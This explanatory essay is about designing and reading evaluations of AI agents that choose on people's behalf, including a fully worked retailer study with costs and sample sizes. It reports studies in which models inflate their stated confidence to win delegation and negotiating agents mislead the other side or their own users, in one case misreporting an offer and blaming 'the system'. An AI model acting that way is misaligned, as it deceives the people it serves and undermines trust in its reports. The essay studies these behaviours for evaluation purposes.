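Suppose an evaluator runs the flight agent five times for each of 200 travelers. For a given traveler, the match rate varies between runs with a variance of 64, or a standard deviation of 8 points. The travelers' five-run averages have a variance of 156.8. Those averages still contain a fifth of the variance between runs, so

$$\sigma_P^2 = 156.8 - \frac{64}{5} = 144,$$

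which is a standard deviation of 12 points. Principals therefore account for 144/208, or 69%, of the variance in a single run. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found shares between 59% and 95% for coding problems.

To compare two agents, the evaluator runs both for the same travelers. A traveler whose tastes are hard to predict lowers both agents' match rates, so taking the difference between the rates removes much of the variation between travelers. The margins of error below assume that the true difference between the agents has a standard deviation of only 5 points across travelers, and that both agents vary equally between runs.

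| | One agent's match rate | Difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 200 travelers, 1 run each | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 200 travelers, 10 runs each | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 400 travelers, 1 run each | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |

Ten runs barely improve the estimate for one agent, and even unlimited runs would leave a margin of error of about 1.7 points. But ten runs halve the margin of error when comparing two agents. An evaluator choosing between two agents should therefore rerun them first and recruit more people only if the difference is still unclear.

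The single agent's true margin is 1.7 points. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent observations would wrongly give 0.6 points.

### Do stated probabilities work as beliefs?

An agent can also state how sure it is that the traveler will like a ticket. Economists judge people's stated beliefs partly by whether they fit what people do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied that standard to models in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with a lot of reasoning. In one conversation, they described a patient and asked how likely the patient was to have a condition such as heart disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. A person's answer to the first question can influence their answer to the second, but a model carries nothing over to a new conversation.

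Their strictest test works like this. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 60% chance of heart disease but is more likely to diagnose the one who really has it. The model must have used information that its 60% left out. If the stated probability $p$ were the belief behind the decision $a$, then the patient's true condition $\theta$ would be of no further help in predicting the decision:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p.$$

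This holds for any rational decision-maker, however much weight it gives to false alarms or missed cases, so Yamin and colleagues didn't have to assume particular weights for the models.

All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed the test, but many failed only mildly. Knowing the patient's true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% in some cases and by as much as 23% in others. Only one combination significantly violated a looser test, which requires that a higher stated probability make a model more inclined to diagnose the condition than to rule it out.

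Some of the failures may come from noise. When Yamin and colleagues asked the same question again, the stated probability typically moved by about ten percentage points. If a model's estimate is steady but its reports scatter around it, a single report will miss information that the decision uses. Averaging several reports for each patient would show how much of the failure remains when there is less noise. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, since a model that decides and reports at random would also pass.

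Yamin and colleagues also told the models that a scoring rule would apply to their answers. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the stated probabilities about as little as asking the question again did, which fits the finding that promises of money had no effect. A proper scoring rule still measures how well a model's probabilities match what happened, but it gives the model an incentive only if a developer trains the model to score well.

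### When irrelevant cues change the choice

A model can estimate probabilities well and still choose badly. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained three times in four and a bad one gained one time in four. Over six rounds, the model could learn from the results which kind it had. After $n$ results, of which $k$ were gains, Bayes' rule gives

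$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,n-2k}}.$$

If the stock has a chance $p$ of being good, it earns $10p - 5$ dollars on average, which beats the bond only when $p$ is above 80%. After one gain, $p$ is 75% and the stock earns $2.50 on average, so the bond is better. After two gains, $p$ is 90% and the average rises to $4, so the stock is better.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture, such as a joyful man in front of a pile of money or a crying athlete, and asked what memories it brought to mind. Zheng told the models that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock more often after cheerful pictures. Zheng puts the increase at 16.8 percentage points, which is ten times the effect of moving up one tenth in a ranking of the pictures by cheerfulness. The top tenth is only nine steps above the bottom tenth, so about 15 points is a fairer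 figure. The probabilities the models stated hardly changed with the pictures and stayed close to the Bayesian answer.

Question order explains part of this contrast. Zheng normally asked for the probability at the end of the round, after the model had seen how the stock performed. When the probability question came straight after the picture, cheerful pictures also raised the stated probabilities slightly.

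Choosing the stock at 70% isn't necessarily an error, because the cutoff of 0.8 applies only to someone who cares only about average earnings. Choosing the stock after one picture and the bond after another is much harder to defend. The GPT-5 models were less affected than the older ones, so evaluators should repeat the test on each new model. For the flight agent, they could add a cheerful holiday photo to half of the runs and see whether the agent books more expensive tickets in those runs.

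An earlier comparison also found that skill with probabilities and rational choice don't always go together, so a quiz on probabilities is a poor substitute for observing an agent's choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models that are now old on questions from psychology experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while its predecessor answered two correctly. But on four of six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer, which violates expected utility theory. The older Claude 2 did so on one.

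### Confidence reports that win business

An agent's stated confidence may also depend on what it gains from the report. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who can do a task herself or pay an agent a fee to try it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. If she does the task herself, she never finds out how the agent would have done.

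Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If users believed that every agent reported honestly, they would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. An agent could therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

Next, a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. In another version, the model answered multiple-choice math questions and had to estimate its own chance of success.

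| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The second row matters most to a user because it shows how well the reports separate good answers from bad ones. If she knows that the agent always exaggerates by ten points, she can subtract ten, but she can't tell good answers from bad ones when their reports are the same. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting in the first version would destroy 68% of what users stood to gain from delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how the model reported could recover less than a third of that loss.

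This doesn't show that commercial agents chase fees, because the experiment gave the model that role and used a formula to simulate the user. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human approval could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

A good score in an evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee candor in use. Proper scoring rules make truth the best report only for a forecaster with no other stake in the answer. Take an agent that earns up to $10 under the quadratic rule and thinks a match is 60% likely. During the evaluation, it does best to report 60%. Suppose that customers later delegate only to agents that report at least 80%. Reporting 80% lowers its expected score by

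$$10 \times (0.8 - 0.6)^2 = \$0.40,$$

so it gains from exaggerating if the customer's fee is more than 40 cents. Most agents in use face no scoring rule at all. Scoring them would also be difficult, because nobody sees how an agent would have done on the tasks that customers kept.

An evaluator can check whether the agent overstates its confidence to customers by asking for that confidence twice, once in a neutral conversation and once in the sales setting where the customer will decide whether to use it. If the agent reports higher confidence in the sales setting but those reports are no more accurate, customers need a separate record of how often it succeeds.

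### Negotiating while the user is present

In Ellis and Huang's study, the used-car experiment and Anthropic's market, participants wrote their instructions and then left the agent to work alone. Many real agents check in with their users as they work. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as selling a bicycle or dividing $100. In half of the negotiations, one side's agent could consult its user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

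Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one, but they were also more likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, or to bargain over terms outside the negotiation (5.5% against 2.6%). They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand more often (17% against 3%). In 14.3% of negotiations with a user present, the agent misled or pressured its own user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. This rate has no baseline, since an agent can't mislead an absent user, and it ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

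Pan and colleagues also tried a passive user who replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you." The gain in earnings disappeared, but 8.6% of agents still misled or pressured the user. In one of these negotiations, the agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system."

The experiment varied both whether a user was present and how the agent learned the user's preferences. Agents working alone could read the preferences in their prompt, whereas agents with a user had to ask for them. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from having to ask. Giving both kinds of agent the same written preferences at the start would separate this effect from that of the user's presence.

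Scores based only on earnings would have missed the bad behavior, which was almost unrelated to how much an agent earned. An evaluator can reuse old written instructions to test a new model, but not old conversations, because the new model will ask different questions and get different answers. To test an agent that checks in with its user, the evaluator needs new participants or simulated users, and simulated users may not react as real ones do.

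### Participants who use AI

Some of the human data may also come from models, because participants can have a model do the tasks, and paying for accuracy gives them more reason to do so. Belotti and colleagues estimate that, at 25 cents per correct answer, a participant could make a profit using any of the 23 models they tested. The best single models got 82.5% of answers right, and a participant who picked the best model for each task would get 93%.

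In an evaluation of delegates, AI use could distort the standard itself. Suppose one participant in ten asks a chatbot which lottery to pick, and the agent matches the chatbot's picks 90% of the time but real people's only 74% of the time. The measured match rate would be

$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 74\% = 75.6\%,$$

and the agent would seem to know people better than it does.

Studies mostly detect chatbot use by looking for copying, as Ellis and Huang did with pasted instructions and He and colleagues did with text copied from the screen. Both signs are imperfect, because someone can read a question aloud to a chatbot on a phone and type in the reply, and someone who pastes may have written the text herself in another window. Excluding people who use chatbots also changes what an evaluation measures. If many customers will have a chatbot write their instructions, the results will show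 how well people express themselves, but not how well the agent will serve its customers.

Belotti and colleagues suggest offering similar tasks with and without pay, because a model's accuracy won't change with pay. They also suggest looking for participants who neither improve with practice nor tire. These checks may help with whole groups, but they are weak evidence against any one person. Camerer and Hogarth's review found that pay often doesn't change people's average performance either.

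*The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation* (Brooksby and Morozova, 2025), a registered trial, addresses the problem directly. The plan was to give half of the participants a chat window with a language model while they made paid choices about risk, delay and sharing money. The trial would record who used the model and what they asked, and would measure what participants would pay to have it decide for them. According to the registration's abstract, offering AI didn't substantially change outcomes across all the types of preference, but using it had a noticeable effect on less intuitive tasks and on tasks where the AI could suggest a particular number. However, the registration lists the trial as still in development and gives no data or paper, so these statements don't yet count as results. With 64 people per group in the risk tasks, the trial could reliably detect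 only fairly large effects there, of about half a standard deviation or more.

A larger registered study, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, plans to randomly vary the base pay and bonuses of about 3,000 online participants. That could show whether paying for accuracy leads more people to use AI. An evaluator can also use Brooksby and Morozova's design, giving a random half of the participants an AI inside the experiment. If both halves make similar choices, outside AI use is less likely to have distorted the results.

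## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

Suppose a retailer has built two shopping agents and wants to know which to offer its customers. Both read a customer's instruction and choose from the same catalog. The terse agent returns only its picks, while the chatty agent adds a friendly sentence or two about each. The results below are invented for illustration, but the sample size comes from real data. The goods are household items that sell for about $20, such as kettles and lamps, because mailing a lamp costs much less than flying someone to Washington.

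### The order of screens

1. The participant reads how payment works and takes a four-question quiz. She gets two attempts.
2. She writes one instruction, which both agents receive. Each agent replies with a summary of what it thinks she wants.
3. She chooses between two items 16 times, with one pair per screen. Thirteen of the pairs are new, and three are unannounced repeats.
4. For each agent, she states the chance that it picked the same item as she did in one of the 13 pairs, drawn at random.
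5. She sees both agents' picks from those pairs, along with the chatty agent's comments.
6. She rates her satisfaction with each agent from 1 to 7. The ratings earn her nothing.
7. She chooses one agent to pick for her from 13 further pairs that she hasn't seen.
8. A draw determines what she receives.

The agents make all their choices right after step 2, and the evaluator saves those choices. Half of the participants do step 7 before step 6, because someone who has just given an agent a rating of 6 may choose it to seem consistent. The ratings come before the draw so that a participant who gets an ugly lamp doesn't blame the agent that picked it.

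Whoever selects the pairs can bias the result without meaning to. If the terse agent is unusually good with kitchenware, a test with many saucepans will make it look better than it is. Niederle calls the general problem g-hacking, short for "game-hacking". Researchers try several situations, choose the one that gives the result they want, and present it as if they had picked it at random. One remedy she describes is random selection. The retailer could use a computer to draw 130 pairs at random from its catalog, then show each participant 13 of them.

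Niederle also discourages most pilot studies, because researchers get attached to whatever "worked" in a small sample. She accepts pilots that check whether answers vary enough to be informative. Here, 30 people would be enough to show whether the quiz is confusing or whether everyone picks the same item in most pairs. The evaluator shouldn't use the pilot to see which agent is ahead.

### What counts in the draw

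A single number from 000 to 999 decides what each participant receives.

| What may count | Decisions | Chance that each one counts | Chance for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own choices | 16 | 1 in 40 | 40% |
| The terse agent's choices | 13 | 1 in 100 | 13% |
| The chatty agent's choices | 13 | 1 in 100 | 13% |
| Further choices by the agent she picked | 13 | 1 in 50 | 26% |
| Her predictions | 2 | 1 in 25 | 8% |

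If the number falls on a choice, the evaluator mails her the chosen item. If it falls on a prediction, she has a chance to win $20 under the binarized scoring rule. The evaluator tells her on screen only that a truthful answer gives her the best chance of winning, and she can ask for the formula afterwards. She never receives both an item and a prediction prize, so she can't hedge.

Online participants may doubt that the draw is fair. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) used the Pennsylvania state lottery, whose results participants could look up, to decide whom to pay. The retailer could add a public three-digit lottery result to a number that each participant saw on her first screen, and use the last three digits of the sum for the draw.

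Suppose a participant's preferred item in a pair is worth $6 more to her than the other one. A careless choice of her own then costs her an average of $6/40, or 15 cents. A better instruction that leads to one more correct pick in each of the three agent sets is worth

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{50}\right) \times \$6 = 24 \text{ cents}.$$

### How many people

The sample size depends on how much the difference between the agents' match rates varies from person to person. In the lottery study by Ellis and Huang, the average difference between the two agents had a standard error of 0.009 with 266 people. That implies a standard deviation of

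$$\sigma = 0.009 \times \sqrt{266} \approx 0.147,$$

or about 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people. A gap of three points requires about 190 people, and a gap of two points requires about 425. The retailer decides that a gap of less than two points wouldn't affect which agent it offers, so it needs 425. Ellis and Huang dropped about a tenth of the people who finished, so the retailer recruits 480 and expects to keep about 433.

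The published standard error is rounded, so detecting a two-point gap could require anywhere from about 375 to 470 people. The variation may also differ for household goods. After the first 100 participants, the evaluator can recalculate the standard deviation and adjust the target sample size, as long as nobody looks at which agent is ahead.

Most of the variation comes from asking each person so few questions. Ellis and Huang's agents disagreed on 25% of the pairs. With 13 pairs per person, that alone would produce a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.25/13} \approx 0.139$. With 26 pairs per person, roughly 235 people would be enough to detect a two-point gap, but the session would be longer and each of the participant's own choices would be worth only about 8 cents.

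### What it costs

The budget assumes a $5 fee for a 25-minute session, $7 for shipping, and a recruitment site that charges a third of what participants receive in cash. It compares delivering to everyone with paying one randomly chosen participant in ten.

| | Everyone paid | One in ten paid |
|---|---|---|
| Participation fees, 480 people | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Goods and shipping at $27 each | $11,934 | $1,188 |
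| Prediction prizes, about $16 per person on average | $608 | $64 |
| $1 each for 60 people who fail the quiz | $60 | $60 |
| Recruitment site | $1,023 | $841 |
| Total | $16,025 | $4,553 |

Some evidence supports the cheaper version. Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis (2024), in *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments*, asked people across the United States to bid for a steak and shipped the steaks in dry-ice coolers. Bids with a 10% or even a 1% chance of counting were statistically indistinguishable from bids that were certain to count, while hypothetical bids were higher.

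But bidding for a steak is one decision about a familiar food. The retailer's participants have to write an instruction and compare 16 pairs, and if only one in ten participants is paid, a careless choice costs them 1.5 cents on average instead of 15. An evaluator unsure whether this matters could randomly assign half of the participants to each payment rule, for about $10,300. If those with a one-in-ten chance of being paid contradict themselves more often on the repeated pairs, they are probably being less careful.

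### Reading the results

Suppose the retailer pays everyone and gets the following results from 433 people. The last column includes 95% margins of error.

| | Terse agent | Chatty agent | Terse minus chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 72.1% | 69.4% | 2.7 ± 1.4 points |
| Match rate without the instruction | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| Match rate that participants predicted | 70% | 78% | −8 ± 2 points |
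| Share who chose it for the further pairs | 43% | 57% | −14 ± 9 points |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 5.6 | −0.5 ± 0.1 |

The terse agent almost certainly has the higher match rate. Its advantage is about 2.7 percentage points, or one more correct pick in every 37. The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.1 points, so the study hasn't established that it exceeds the two points the retailer cares about.

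If the gap had been only 0.5 points, the retailer might have wanted to treat the agents as equally good. The lack of a statistically significant gap doesn't justify this, since a tiny study would also fail to find one. *Steering clear of experimental economics hazards*, an online guide, recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within limits set in advance. Here the interval would run from −0.7 to 1.7 points, within the limits of two points either way, so the retailer could treat the agents as equivalent.

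The second row gives the floor. Participants made the same choice again in 81% of the repeated pairs, so the ceiling is between 81% and 89%. The terse agent's score is between a third and a half of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so both agents could still improve a lot.

Participants predicted about two points too low for the terse agent and almost nine points too high for the chatty one. The summaries in step 2 are a likely cause, since a warm paragraph about someone's tastes can sound more perceptive than a single line.

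Most people then chose the chatty agent for the further pairs. The choice affected only which item might arrive, and the agent sent no more comments, so enjoying its comments was not a good reason to pick it. Participants had already seen both agents' picks, but few could have noticed the other agent's 2.7-point advantage, which amounts to only about a third of a pick in 13. At $6 per mismatch, choosing the chatty agent costs a customer about 16 cents per purchase.

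The chatty agent also gets higher satisfaction ratings, even though its match rate is lower. To test whether the agent's comments raise its ratings, the retailer can recruit another group and have the chatty agent write comments for the terse agent's picks. If the terse agent's rating rises to 5.6, the retailer can combine those better picks with the pleasant comments in one product.

People would also be right to prefer the chatty agent if most of its mismatches were on pairs they barely cared about. The evaluator could check this by having participants price a few of the items.

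Real shoppers have shown a similar split between ratings and choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers pick a book through either a search page or a chatbot. Chatbot users rated the experience and their satisfaction higher, but they were not significantly more likely to keep the book when offered $1 instead, and were no more confident that it suited them.

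### Testing whether ratings can replace paid choices

If ratings reliably identified the agent with the higher match rate, the retailer could save about $12,000 on goods and shipping. The same data provide a first test. For participant $i$, let $M_i$ be the terse agent's match rate minus the chatty agent's, in points, and let $R_i$ be the difference between her ratings of them. The evaluator fits the line

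$$M_i = \alpha + \beta R_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, so that each rating point in favor of an agent goes with a match rate one point higher. The average of $R_i$ is −0.5 and the average of $M_i$ is 2.7, so $\alpha$ must be 3.2. The ratings contain some information, but they would still mislead the retailer. Among people who rate the agents equally, the terse agent is ahead by 3.2 points. The evaluator should expect the two agents to match a participant equally well only if she rates the chatty agent 3.2 points higher. Ratings can identify the better agent only if $\beta$ is positive and $\alpha$ is close to zero.

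Ratings could still be useful even if $M_i$ and $R_i$ were weakly correlated. In the lottery study, noise from the small number of questions accounted for about 0.019 of the total variance of 0.022. Only about 11% of the variance reflected real differences between people, so even a perfect rating would have had a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.11} \approx 0.33$ with the measured difference.

Two agents also provide only one comparison, while 12 agents provide 66. With 12, the evaluator can count how often the higher-rated agent in a pair also has the higher match rate. Suppose this happens in 55% of pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.3 points, and in 95% of pairs whose ratings differ by more than 0.8. The retailer could then rely on ratings when the gap is large and pay for choices when it is small. It should first confirm the rule on new agents, and check it again if developers start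 training agents to earn high ratings.

*The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) is a model for this kind of work. Falk and colleagues wanted cheap survey questions that would predict paid choices about risk, delay, trust and generosity. They tried about 30 questions for each preference on 409 students in Bonn. The students answered the questions and made the corresponding paid choices a week apart, so that they would be less tempted to make the two agree. For several preferences, the researchers averaged the results of two paid experiments to reduce noise. They also checked candidate questions on separate data, because the question that predicts best out of 30 in one sample may do so partly by chance.

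The single best predictor was usually a hypothetical version of the paid experiment. This suggests that before relying on satisfaction scores, the retailer should try asking people to make the same 13 choices without delivering anything. Hypothetical answers may exaggerate how much people would spend, but that matters less here because both agents face the same choices.

*Steering clear of experimental economics hazards* suggests combining paid and unpaid measures into one index when both are noisy signals of the same thing. The retailer's results don't meet that condition. The terse agent leads by about 0.2 standard deviations on match rate and trails by about 0.4 on satisfaction (if the rating differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points). Averaging the two measures would favor the chatty agent and hide the fact that each measure favors a different agent, which is what the retailer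 most needs to know.

### Outcomes that are too costly, slow or harmful

The design works because a lamp is cheap, arrives within days and does no damage. A random draw can extend it to more expensive goods. If one of the 480 participants receives a $30,000 car, each of her own choices has a 1 in 19,200 chance of determining which car she gets. When the better car is worth $2,000 more to her, carelessly choosing the other one costs her about 10 cents on average, not much less than in the study of household goods. But people may not take such small chances seriously, and the steak experiment didn't test chances below 1%.

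Evaluators can deliver some delayed outcomes if participants trust them to pay later. Falk and colleagues mailed some payments 12 months after the session. But evaluators can't carry out a 30-year retirement plan. Paying participants according to one year's returns would give them a reason to want an agent that does well over one year, which may require a different portfolio from one meant for 30 years.

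The paid method is hardest to use for harmful mistakes, which are the ones people most need to know about. An evaluator can't let an agent choose someone's medication or lose her savings to see whether she regrets it. The evaluator can instead have the agent make these decisions without carrying them out, and ask doctors or financial experts to judge its choices. Another option is to assign participants a goal and pay them small sums for reaching it. Removing the dangerous options would also make the study safe, but it would make an agent that would have picked one look better than it is.

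### Judging someone else's study

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments on how people make decisions with AI, found that eight of 97 papers gave no information about incentives.

The study by Salvi and colleagues is careful and well documented, which makes it a good one to practice on. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61% of people picked one, compared with 22% on the search page. People who shopped with the promoting chatbot kept their book about as often as people in the other groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction.

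The stakes make that conclusion doubtful. About two-thirds of participants took the $1, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took $2. The choice shows only whether a book is worth more than $1 to someone, so it wouldn't detect steering her from a book worth $5 to her to one worth $3. With about 400 people in each group, the difference in keep rates also has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points. The bonus depended on the answer people gave after learning about the sponsorship. The comparison uses their earlier answer, which therefore had no consequences, though participants presumably didn't know that.

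Salvi and colleagues also found out after collecting the data that they couldn't send the promised books, so they paid people the retail price instead. They are right that this couldn't have affected the answers, since everyone had expected real books. But it could make participants more skeptical of the next study. A trial delivery before the launch would probably have revealed the problem.

Their participants had agreed to take part in studies that involve deception, and learned about the sponsorship at the end. Most experimental economists would still object to a chatbot that occasionally made false claims about the books. Many accept not telling participants how an answer will be used later, as Niederle did in an experiment where performance in the first round affected pay in the fourth.

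Salvi and colleagues excluded people who failed either of two attention checks. These checks catch people who don't read, but someone can read every word and still misunderstand how she will be paid. A quiz about the payment rule is better at catching that misunderstanding. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* dismissed people who answered its comprehension question incorrectly. If the retailer did the same after one mistake, however, it would be left with the most careful readers, who probably write better instructions than its customers do.

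People who leave on their own can distort results too. In Anthropic's employee market, 61 of the 69 participants started the final survey and 52 finished it. If the 17 who didn't finish were less happy with their agents, the survey results overstate general satisfaction.

Salvi and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. They report several predictions that failed, including one that chatbots would lead more people to keep their book. This is a good sign, because researchers who hide failures would have left those predictions out.

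Niederle sees no real harm in preregistration but thinks it solves a fairly small problem. In her example, a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and researchers' bias turns 10% of negative results into positive ones. If only one study tests the hypothesis, a positive result makes it 85% likely to be true. If ten studies could have been run and readers see only the first positive one, the figure falls to 56%. A company could likewise register ten evaluations on different goods and publicize only the one its agent won, so a reader should look for the company's other registrations.

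| What to check | What a good study reports | Signs that something went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Questions about the payment rule, and how many people failed | Only attention checks; many people picking options that are worse in every respect |
| Preregistration | A plan dated before the first participant, with the main measure and the smallest gap that matters | A headline result that isn't in the plan; registered studies that never appeared |
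| Exclusions | Rules set in advance, and the number dropped from each group | More people missing from one group; a result that disappears when they are put back |
| Undisclosed features | The full instructions, and a list of what participants didn't know | A false statement; an omission that led people to act against their own interests |
| Stakes | The chance that each decision counts, and what a mistake costs | A fraction of a cent for hard work; nearly everyone giving the same answer |
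| Delivery | Confirmation that participants received what they chose | Substitutes after the fact; "purchases" that nobody carried out |
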